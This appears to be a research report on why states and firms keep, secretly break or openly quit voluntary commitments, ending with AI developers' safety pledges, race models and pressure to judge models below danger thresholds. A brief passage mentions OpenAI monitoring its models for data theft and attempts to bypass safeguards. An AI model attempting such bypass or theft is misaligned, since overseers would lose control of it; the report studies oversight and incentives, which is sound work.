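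In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's board formally found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, almost three weeks later. North Korea denied any violation. In a memorandum issued by the United Nations (1995), it complained that the agency's director had treated unconfirmed "inconsistencies" as established facts.

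The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. The following year, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. North Korea had used its announced exit to bargain, and the notice period gave the United States time to respond.

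North Korea completed its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003, after American officials had confronted it with evidence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford writes that the country left after it was caught cheating for the second time. Ford is not a neutral observer, since he was an American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation until 2021, but the order of events is not in dispute.

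North Korea's withdrawal had few immediate consequences. By Ford's account, China kept the UN Security Council from acting until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The Council then imposed increasingly severe sanctions between 2006 and 2017. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea has left. At their conferences, officials put its nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would imply North Korea was still a member and discarding it would imply the exit was valid.

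The main difference between this case and the germ weapons programme is that outsiders were better able to check compliance. The IAEA could compare North Korea's declarations with its own measurements, and within about a year of the new agreement it had found enough to demand more access. The inspections made North Korea's secret violation harder to sustain, and it responded by turning to open withdrawal rather than complying.

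### A missile treaty that the accuser left

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It had some of the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War, but they ended in 2001, once both sides had destroyed their missiles. After that each country had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

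In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty, including by placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire banned missiles. NATO's members endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

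If the American accusation is right, Russia had a strong reason to prefer secrecy. Russian leaders had complained since at least 2007 that the treaty barred them from building missiles that countries such as China were building, and they could have withdrawn with six months' notice. But an open withdrawal would have freed the United States to build such missiles and offer them to allies in Europe and Asia. A secret violation would have let Russia have its new missile without that response for as long as the violation stayed hidden or disputed.

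The United States found it easier to leave because it could blame Russia. Its allies regretted the end of the treaty but did not treat the American exit as the original breach. A party that leaves in response to another's violation can expect milder consequences than one that leaves first, if others believe the accusation. This creates a risk, because a party that wants to leave anyway also gains by accusing its partner. In 2019, American officials also wanted to leave so that they could match Chinese missiles that the treaty had never covered.

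### Landmines work better when the enemy knows about them

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

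A government could violate this convention quietly for a while, because members report each year on their stockpiles but face no routine inspections. But secret mines would not have helped the four ministers discourage a Russian attack. They described their recommendation as a message that their countries would use every measure needed to defend themselves. The mines would also have been hard to conceal in democracies with active parliaments and newspapers, since an army has to buy them, train soldiers to lay them and tell its allies where they are.

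The Soviet planners had made the opposite choice, giving up deterrence to achieve surprise. The countries on Russia's border needed deterrence, and surprise was of no use to them. Detection was unlikely enough in both cases to make secrecy possible, but only the Soviet Union had anything to gain from it.

Humanitarian organisations and some other members of the convention criticised the exits, but no one imposed sanctions. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The five countries probably limited the diplomatic damage by leaving together and giving the same reason, since critics found it harder to single out any one of them as unreliable.

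### How much does leaving a treaty cost?

Individual cases can't establish how much leaving a treaty usually harms a country's relations with others, because those relations change for many other reasons. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt tried to measure this harm across the 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations for which he had records of at least one ratification between 1945 and 2010. These treaties had 74,255 ratifications. He counted 572 unilateral exits, in which one country left while others remained bound, and focused on the 222 that were the first from their treaty. Later exits are harder to interpret because one departure makes others more likely.

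His measure of cooperation is the number of treaties that a country ratifies each year to which the exiting country already belongs. He compared countries that were members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries that were not, before and after the exit. This is a difference-in-differences design. The change among non-members serves as an estimate of what would have happened among members if nobody had left. Schmidt illustrates it with a small invented example:

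| Average number of treaties joined with the exiting country | Before exit | After exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the abandoned treaty | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Members joined one fewer treaty on average, but non-members also joined half a treaty fewer, so Schmidt attributes only the remaining half to the exit. This assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the exit. To make that more plausible, he matched each member with non-members that had similar trade, power, political systems and past cooperation with the exiting country. The two groups moved in parallel before the exits. When he treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier, he found no drop in cooperation before the real date.

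After a country left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, relative to non-members. The estimates ranged from 5.3 per cent one year after the exit to 9.8 per cent after four years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this is a noticeable but not severe loss of about 29 ratifications out of an expected 368.

Schmidt expected the reaction to be stronger when an exit attracted more attention, which he calls salience. He had no direct measure of attention, so he used four indirect ones. The reaction was stronger when the treaty was a major one deposited with the UN Secretary-General, when the exiting country was a great power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the country left an international organisation's founding charter.

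The material harm an exit caused also mattered. Leaving an economic or security treaty hurts the remaining members directly, whereas the harm from leaving a human rights or environmental treaty is more diffuse. Exits of both kinds reduced later cooperation on similar subjects, but exits from economic and security treaties had a substantially larger effect on cooperation in unrelated areas. This spillover effect shrank when Schmidt excluded treaties that belonged to both groups, so it is less certain than the main result.

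Non-members barely reacted, though withdrawal is public and they could draw the same conclusions as members about the exiting country's reliability. Schmidt concludes that damaged relationships matter more than general reputation. His main case is France's 1966 decision to leave the treaty governing NATO forces on its territory. President Charles de Gaulle had signalled the move for years, but France's allies were still furious. When de Gaulle said that American troops must leave, the American secretary of state asked whether that included the dead ones in military cemeteries. American and West German officials sought harsher terms in later negotiations to punish France, against President Lyndon Johnson's orders. The Soviet Union, which was not a member, offered France an alliance or a non-aggression treaty. France's cooperation with its allies recovered by 1972, sooner than in Schmidt's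 average case.

These findings weaken Helfer's suggestion that a government can earn credit by leaving through the proper procedure. Nearly all of the 222 exits in the data followed the rules, and only 2 broke the treaty's terms on notice, but members still reacted badly. The chair of the group of least developed countries called the first American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement a "betrayal", although the agreement expressly allows members to leave. Non-members may well give the credit Helfer describes.

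Leaving a treaty can also change public opinion at home, an effect Schmidt did not measure. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate surveyed Americans before and after President Trump announced in January 2025 that the country would leave the Paris agreement again. They report in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) that support among Republicans fell by 9.3 percentage points. A leader whose supporters adopt his view of a treaty after he leaves it faces less opposition at home than earlier polls would suggest.

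### Undetected cheating is missing from the data

Schmidt's estimate covers only formal withdrawals. A country that stops complying without filing a notice does not appear in his records as having left, so he can't compare the 7.9 per cent drop with what happens to a country whose partners catch it cheating. The penalty for detected cheating might be much larger, about the same or, to judge by the germ weapons case, sometimes smaller.

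Governments also choose whether to leave a treaty, and those that expect a severe reaction are more likely to stay, or to cheat. The exits in the data therefore probably drew milder reactions than the exits that never happened would have. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, the category that includes the germ weapons, nuclear, missile and landmine treaties, so the average depends much more on the 121 exits from economic agreements.

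No dataset could include cheating that nobody has discovered. A researcher who studied compliance with the whaling convention in 1990 would have accepted most of the Soviet catch figures as accurate. The Soviet germ weapons programme would have appeared as a disputed accusation. We know about both because the Soviet Union collapsed and some of its scientists talked. Most secrets don't come out that way. The known cases therefore make secret violation look more likely to fail than it is, and nobody can say by how much.

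### From secret violation to exit

The cases support several conditions in the payoff comparison. Governments cheated when outsiders could verify little, as with germ weapons, or when the inspectors were on the violator's side, as on Soviet whaling ships. They also cheated when leaving openly would have freed competitors from their own limits, which fits Soviet whaling and, if the accusation is true, the Russian missile. They left openly when violating the treaty in secret would have been useless, as with landmines, or impossible, as with Japanese whaling.

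The evidence on penalties is much weaker. Soviet leaders may have cheated because they thought they were unlikely to be caught, but they may also have expected little to happen if they were. They were largely right to expect little, since American officials announced the violation every year without stopping it. The cases cannot separate the two explanations, because the treaties with the weakest verification also had the weakest sanctions.

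North Korea shows that a state can violate a treaty secretly and later withdraw openly. It cheated, was caught, announced its exit, stayed in return for concessions, cheated again, was caught again and left. Iran has also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after being caught violating it, according to Ford. A violator that has been caught has already lost most of the trust it would have lost by leaving honestly, so it loses little more by leaving. If leaving also lets it avoid part of the penalty, secret violation becomes more attractive from the start. In the earlier numerical example, if leaving saved a violator 3 of the 15 it loses when caught, it would cheat at any detection probability below 5/12 (about 0.42), rather than only below one third.

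Several governments have proposed ways to close this loophole. France has argued that a country which violates the Non-Proliferation Treaty should remain accountable after it leaves. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea withdrew, wanted the Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance. In one version, a withdrawal notice from a country already found in violation would automatically count as a threat to international peace, making sanctions possible. Inspections of its sensitive nuclear facilities would also continue after it left.

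Ford supports deterring withdrawal in almost every case, but he accepts that a treaty with an exit clause should not prevent a country from leaving when its survival is in danger. Penalizing only violators would avoid most of that problem, and countries that had complied could leave as easily as before. Even so, the proposals have made almost no progress. The Security Council's only response was a non-binding resolution in 2009 that encouraged suppliers to arrange for the return of nuclear material if a buyer withdrew. According to Ford, Russia and China had little desire to make withdrawal harder for governments that trouble the United States. Many non-aligned countries objected to any restriction on the right to leave, even when supporters explained that it would apply only to countries already found in violation.

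## What have companies in other industries done with voluntary pledges?

The Soviet Union could sign a treaty against germ weapons and keep making them because nobody had the right to check. Similarly, a company can join a voluntary industry programme that has no inspections or penalties, gain a better reputation and leave the costly work undone. Some managers who practise this symbolic membership mean to deceive, while others sign in good faith and never follow through.

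Economists expect voluntary programmes to go wrong in two ways. Poor performers have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else (adverse selection). Members also have little reason to make an effort once they join, because outsiders can't see whether they do (moral hazard). Other scholars are more hopeful, arguing that executives may be ashamed to lag behind their peers, come to share the programme's values, or learn cheaper ways of doing the work. Researchers were able to test these two views in the American chemical industry.

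### A programme that never expelled anyone

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people. The American public already distrusted chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of them fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

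The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve specific results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so.

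King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American plants have had to file with the government since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms up to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members, and those 130 owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business in each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate.

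The firms that joined were larger and better known than others in the same line of business, and they polluted more. Between 1990 and 1996, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look worse. The evidence that membership slowed progress is therefore weak, but the data contain no evidence that it helped.

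A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found a larger difference. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and firms that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in general cut their pollution by about 4 per cent a year over the same period.

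*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership did reduce accidents, preventing about three a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. Members seem to have carried out only part of the programme.

One likely reason is that a company pays for its own accidents. Barnett and King estimated in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an average accident cut the responsible firm's share price by 1.4 per cent, and that a worker's death cut it by a further 2.6 per cent. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours. It is also harder for outsiders to judge than an explosion, even when the figures are public. King and Lenox had to combine several databases to tell which plants were unusually dirty.

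Barnett and King also measured what the industry gained from Responsible Care. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. In the five years between Bhopal and the start of the programme, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 1.1 per cent of their value. After the programme began, this loss was negligible. Non-members benefited as much as members. Large, well-known firms may have joined anyway because they had the most to lose if the whole industry had a bad reputation.

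### Certification that didn't measure emissions

The industry changed the programme in 2002. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered criticism of the old version by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the earlier codes. From 2005, members also needed certification from independent auditors.

Two studies did not find an effect of third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the emissions of 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared the frequency and severity of accidents at 1,136 member and non-member plants. Certification may still have had an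 effect too small for these methods to detect.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. They did not require emissions to fall to any particular level, so a polluting plant with good paperwork could pass. The auditors whom AI developers are to hire under the White House Accord could similarly confirm that a safety team exists without establishing whether its work makes the models safer.

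American nuclear operators had more success with self-regulation, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown, so an operator that ignored its peers risked government action.

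### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

A 2022 revision of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation made poor performance much easier to see. The signers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, promised to stop advertising money from reaching people who spread disinformation, label political advertising clearly, work with fact-checkers and give researchers access to data. They also had to report against fixed indicators, according to *CoP Monitor*, a review by the Dublin research institute FuJo. A public website published the results.

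Twitter signed before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. The first reports appeared in February 2023. The European Commission praised those of the other large platforms but said Twitter's gave "little specific information and no targeted data", Courthouse News reported. The other platforms had not necessarily kept their promises, since AlgorithmWatch's *Platforms' promises to researchers* (2023) judged that platforms in general had done little to help researchers. But they had filled in the forms, and anyone who compared the reports could easily see that Twitter had not.

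On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, announced that Twitter had left the code. Twitter had not confirmed this by the next day, according to DW's *EU* (2023). The withdrawal was open in that the public knew about it, but the news came from the EU and did not include Twitter's reasons.

The timing suggests a reason for Twitter's withdrawal. Goodwin's *EC Issues First Non-Compliance Fine Under the DSA* (2025) reports that in April the Commission had placed Twitter under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, a new law on online platforms. These duties were to apply from 25 August. The Commission had linked the code to the law, so a signer would soon be sending detailed evidence of its shortcomings to the authority that could fine it. Twitter had also already been embarrassed by a bad report, so it had less to lose by leaving. But a new owner who disliked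 the code might have left anyway. The four other platforms faced the same law and filed their second reports that September, according to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

The company, by then called X, was still bound by the law after it left the code. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act through its paid blue checkmarks, its inadequate advertising archive and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. The code had included promises on advertising transparency and access for researchers too. The EU's later code for general-purpose AI is also tied to a law.

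### Banks quit a climate alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with United Nations support. Members pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. At one point the alliance had 138 members with more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to MIT Sloan.

A bank's targets were public, but it was much harder to tell whether they changed its lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez, 2024) found that member banks neither reduced credit to the sectors they had targeted nor financed more renewable energy. Companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

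An earlier version of the paper, which used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries, found that banks still benefited from making a climate commitment, which raised their ratings for environmental and social responsibility. The banks most exposed to polluting industries were especially likely to make one, much as the dirtier chemical firms had been more likely to join Responsible Care. Many members of the alliance therefore appear to have been symbolic members until late 2024.

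Some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. Banks began to leave in late 2024 because they feared lawsuits, and more left after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada, ESG Dive (2025) reported. In April the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility over their targets, but on 3 October 2025 they voted to close it immediately.

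Researchers who interviewed more than 80 executives and activists think politics mattered less than this history suggests. They argue in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the alliances had never made much business sense, so banks needed only a small push to leave. This is compatible with the lending data, since a bank that had changed little to join could also leave without changing much.

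Most of the major American banks that left the alliance kept their own climate goals. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2030 and 2050 goals, but the other five still had theirs as of March 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. A similar alliance of asset managers survived by lowering its demands. It suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, its largest member, left, and in October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

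### When membership costs more than leaving

In the earlier payoff comparison, the only drawback of belonging to a programme was the work it requires. The banks' experience suggests adding another, M, which a company faces for as long as others see it as a member, whether or not it keeps its promises. For the banks, M was the risk of lawsuits and political attack.

Secret violation is then better for the company than leaving only when the detection probability p is below (X − H − M)/(S + P). With the numbers used before, that limit is one third when M is 0, one fifth when M is 2, and zero when M is 5. When the limit is zero, even a company that is certain it will never be caught gains nothing by violating secretly instead of leaving. M can also cause companies that keep their promises to leave. A bank that intends to pursue its climate targets anyway saves no work by leaving the alliance,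 but it will still leave if M is larger than the exit cost X.

This fits the three programmes reasonably well. Chemical firms could belong to Responsible Care with little effort and pollute more than their peers without losing membership, so they had little reason to leave. The banks stayed while membership was easy and left when it became a liability. The code itself had brought Twitter bad publicity and possibly legal risk.

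Three programmes are too few to prove the rule, and they differ in too many other ways. The banks are the best evidence, because the members had all made much the same promise and the exits began in the country where the political pressure was strongest. Twitter's exit is weaker evidence than either of the others, since the company had changed owners shortly before and its competitors stayed. As with treaties, undetected failures are missing from the evidence. Researchers discovered the weak performance of chemical firms and banks only because governments had collected detailed records of emissions and loans. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

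### How far AI developers resemble them

For now, M is probably low for American AI developers that belong to the White House Accord, because the President sponsored it. That could change under a new administration, or if developers who coordinate their safety practices faced antitrust accusations like those lawmakers made against the banks.

The Accord has only six corporate signers, whereas Responsible Care had 130 members in the sample at the start. A poor performer can't easily go unnoticed in such a small group, but it would also do far more damage if one signer left. Rees thought small numbers had helped the nuclear operators. But government regulation also limited competition among them, while AI developers are racing one another.

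AI also changes much faster than chemical manufacturing. King and Lenox could follow the same 246 chemicals for ten years. A test for dangerous capabilities may become too easy for new models within a year or two, so outsiders have no comparable series of results to show whether a developer is improving. The speed of change also gives a developer a plausible reason to rewrite its pledge, whether or not that is the real reason.

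Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who are neither its developer nor its customers, so it resembles pollution more than a factory accident. If AI developers behave as the chemical firms did, they will be more likely to keep promises that also protect themselves. For example, a developer has more reason of its own to stop thieves from copying its model weights than to spend months testing whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

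## What does an AI developer gain and lose by keeping a safety pledge?

The payoff comparison used a single number, S, for what a company gains when others believe that it keeps its pledge. In practice, that value comes from several groups: employees and recruits, business customers, governments, investors and rival developers. Each can withdraw something different if the company drops the pledge or is shown to have broken it. The saving from abandoning the pledge, G, also has several parts, mainly time, computing power and engineers' work.

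### Who rewards a developer for its promises?

Employees can resign, and recruits can go elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that many recruits joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi quotes this claim in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and adds that candidates may praise a practice just to look like a good cultural fit.

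Resignations over a broken pledge would be better evidence, but the known departures may have had other causes. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors. People with that objection might have left even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

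Business customers can switch suppliers, and Amodei says that a responsible practice sometimes attracts them too. But he gives no figures, and there seems to be no public evidence that a safety pledge has won or lost a developer much business.

Governments can pass laws instead of relying on voluntary pledges. This threat should give companies a reason to keep their pledges, but keeping them can also make a law more likely. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devise the first safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. He hoped that such policies would give lawmakers a minimum standard to build on. He has since found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do, provided it doesn't slow the industry down. A developer that already does what such a law would require may welcome it because it would bind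 rivals as well. There is little evidence that any government has rewarded a particular company for keeping its pledge.

Investors can react to a developer's decisions by selling their shares, and Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 made their reaction easier to observe. Legal experts told NPR that worries about the share price could make it harder for the company to delay a risky model, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission appoints four of the company's seven directors. But one of the experts, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, said that founders and employees could join forces against the trust in a dispute over holding back a model. Employees own an estimated $232 billion in shares, so they could lose a good deal if the price fell.

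The first test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

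Anthropic's caution was not the only likely reason for the rise. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, so the news was partly old. There were also rumours over the weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that it had found a way to break encryption. At most, the day's trading suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

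Rival developers can abandon their own restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Karnofsky, however, thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

### What the safety work costs

Delay sets a developer back because the leading developers are so close together. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In October, according to Tech Trenches, he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These are a chief executive's estimates of his own company's sacrifice, and no outsider saw the original timetable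 for the postponed pretraining.

Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers or research. OpenAI's expanded system monitors its models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. It adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Tighter security in OpenAI's research environments also required much engineering work and caused significant delays.

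Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Only the work that the company would have skipped without a pledge counts as a burden of the promise and belongs in G, because a company would protect its model weights to some extent anyway.

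That extra burden can rise sharply from one capability threshold to the next. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model at the next level of danger would have needed protection against hackers working for governments. Anthropic accepted this requirement when that level seemed distant, but Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders came to think they might well reach it within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

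### Why rivals can all end up cutting corners

How much market position a developer loses through a delay depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two teams to build a dominant AI system. In each round, a team works either safely, at cost c and speed 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed, s. The teams split a small market income, b, in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish the work that would take W rounds at the safe speed wins a large prize, B, and teams that finish together share it. If the winner worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

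In the paper's main example, b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5, W is 100 and B is 10,000. If the chance of disaster is one half, a team's average payoff per round is as follows.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Two safe teams split a prize worth 100 per round. Each also gets 2 from the market and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51 per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. The market adds 2.4, and the risk of disaster halves the total to 76.2. A team earns more by working unsafely whatever its rival does, but if both work unsafely, each gets 38.5 instead of 51, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

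With these speeds, the dilemma exists only when the chance of disaster is between one third and about 78 per cent. Above that range, teams that copy whatever has worked best for others end up working safely anyway. Below it, both teams do better on average by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues treat unsafe work as the socially preferable choice.

That last conclusion rests on the assumption that a disaster harms only the winning team, which is hard to accept for the most dangerous AI systems. The payoffs include only the teams' gains and losses, so they count the winner's lost prize but not any harm to the public. If the model included that harm, society would prefer safe work even at much lower risks of disaster, where the teams would still prefer speed.

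Near the top of the range, the main difficulty is trust. If the chance of disaster is 0.7, a team facing a safe rival earns 51 by working safely and only about 46 by working unsafely. But if the rival works unsafely, the team earns 0.6 by working safely and 23 by working unsafely. Both teams would work safely if each could be sure the other would too, so reliable checks might be enough even without a penalty.

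### Letting the teams make promises

Han and colleagues then let the teams agree to work safely. The agreement holds only if both teams accept it. Some teams openly refuse and work unsafely, while others accept and then cheat. A third type accepts and works safely if its partner also accepts, punishes the partner for cheating, and works unsafely if the partner refuses. The model also includes teams that sign but never punish and teams that work safely without signing. In a simulated population of 100 teams, the more successful strategies spread as other teams copy them.

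When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse to sign an agreement take over. In the lower part of the dilemma range, teams that sign and punish do best, and at higher risks, teams that work safely without an agreement prevail. When the chance of disaster is one half, a team that openly refuses can't take advantage of one that signs and punishes, because the second team responds by working unsafely too. Each then gets 38.5, while two teams that keep an agreement get 51 each, minus a small deduction for making it.

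A cheat could earn 76.2, so the result depends on punishment. In the model, punishment slows both the cheat and the team that imposes it. If punishing only slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, while the cheat slows from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher ends up ahead. If the punisher loses a full unit of speed, it comes to a standstill, and some cheats survive in the population. The results are similar if an outside institution imposes the penalty, and neither team has to slow itself down to punish the other.

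The model never penalises an open refusal. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), from the same line of research, had modelled punishment without prior promises. According to Han and colleagues, that approach can suppress risk-taking even where the teams would gain from it. Penalising only those who sign and cheat avoids this and keeps dishonesty worse for a developer than refusal. In the earlier payoff comparison, this is like raising P, the penalty for being caught, without raising the exit cost X.

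But the punisher in this model always notices the cheating. Suppose instead that a team might not discover early in the race that its partner is cheating, and that its only response if it does is to start working unsafely too. If the chance of disaster is one half, a cheat then gets 76.2 if undetected and 38.5 if detected. Cheating yields more on average than keeping the agreement as long as the probability of detection is below about two thirds.

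Other assumptions favour the agreement, namely that the two teams are equally capable and that neither can sign and later announce that it is leaving. Real penalties may also do little to slow a violator down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the violator's public reputation, but this would deter a company only if some of the groups described above cared enough to act.

The conflict also depends on who competes with whom. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that it shrinks when some participants have far more connections and influence than others, which reduces the need for regulation. The leading AI developers all compete directly with one another, so they probably resemble the simpler case without those differences, in which the conflict is stronger.

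Karnofsky does not think the present race is a prisoner's dilemma. If some rivals would keep working unsafely whatever others did, a developer that works safely is left with the 0.6 in the table. Checking on those rivals would only confirm that they were working unsafely, and an agreement would help only if someone outside the race could penalise them.

### The temptation to find that a model is safe enough

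A developer that has promised to pause at a capability threshold can also avoid pausing by concluding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Karnofsky describes this temptation from inside Anthropic. Under the company's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which could have been extremely damaging to it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

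In the payoff comparison, complying gave 10, leaving openly 12 and secret violation 14 at a detection probability of 0.2. But if the company's tests put the model below the threshold, it can release the model and still say that it has kept its pledge. Its payoff is then S plus G, or 18, with no exit cost and no violation to conceal. Even with a 20 per cent chance that later evidence discredits the tests and the company loses half of S, the expected payoff is 17.

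A more burdensome duty makes all three ways of avoiding it more attractive than compliance. Producing a favourable test result remains the most attractive of the three because it doesn't alarm anyone, critics find it hard to distinguish a slanted measurement from an honest mistake, and nobody has to lie. Employees decide which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, where to put the cut-off and how to interpret a borderline score. They can make each decision in good faith and still favour the same outcome every time.

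Karnofsky had first-hand knowledge of these decisions, and his admission of pressure is unflattering to his employer. But he had argued for about a year that the company should replace the policy, and the pressure was one of his reasons. He is also poorly placed to judge whether the pressure affected the results, since he was under it himself.

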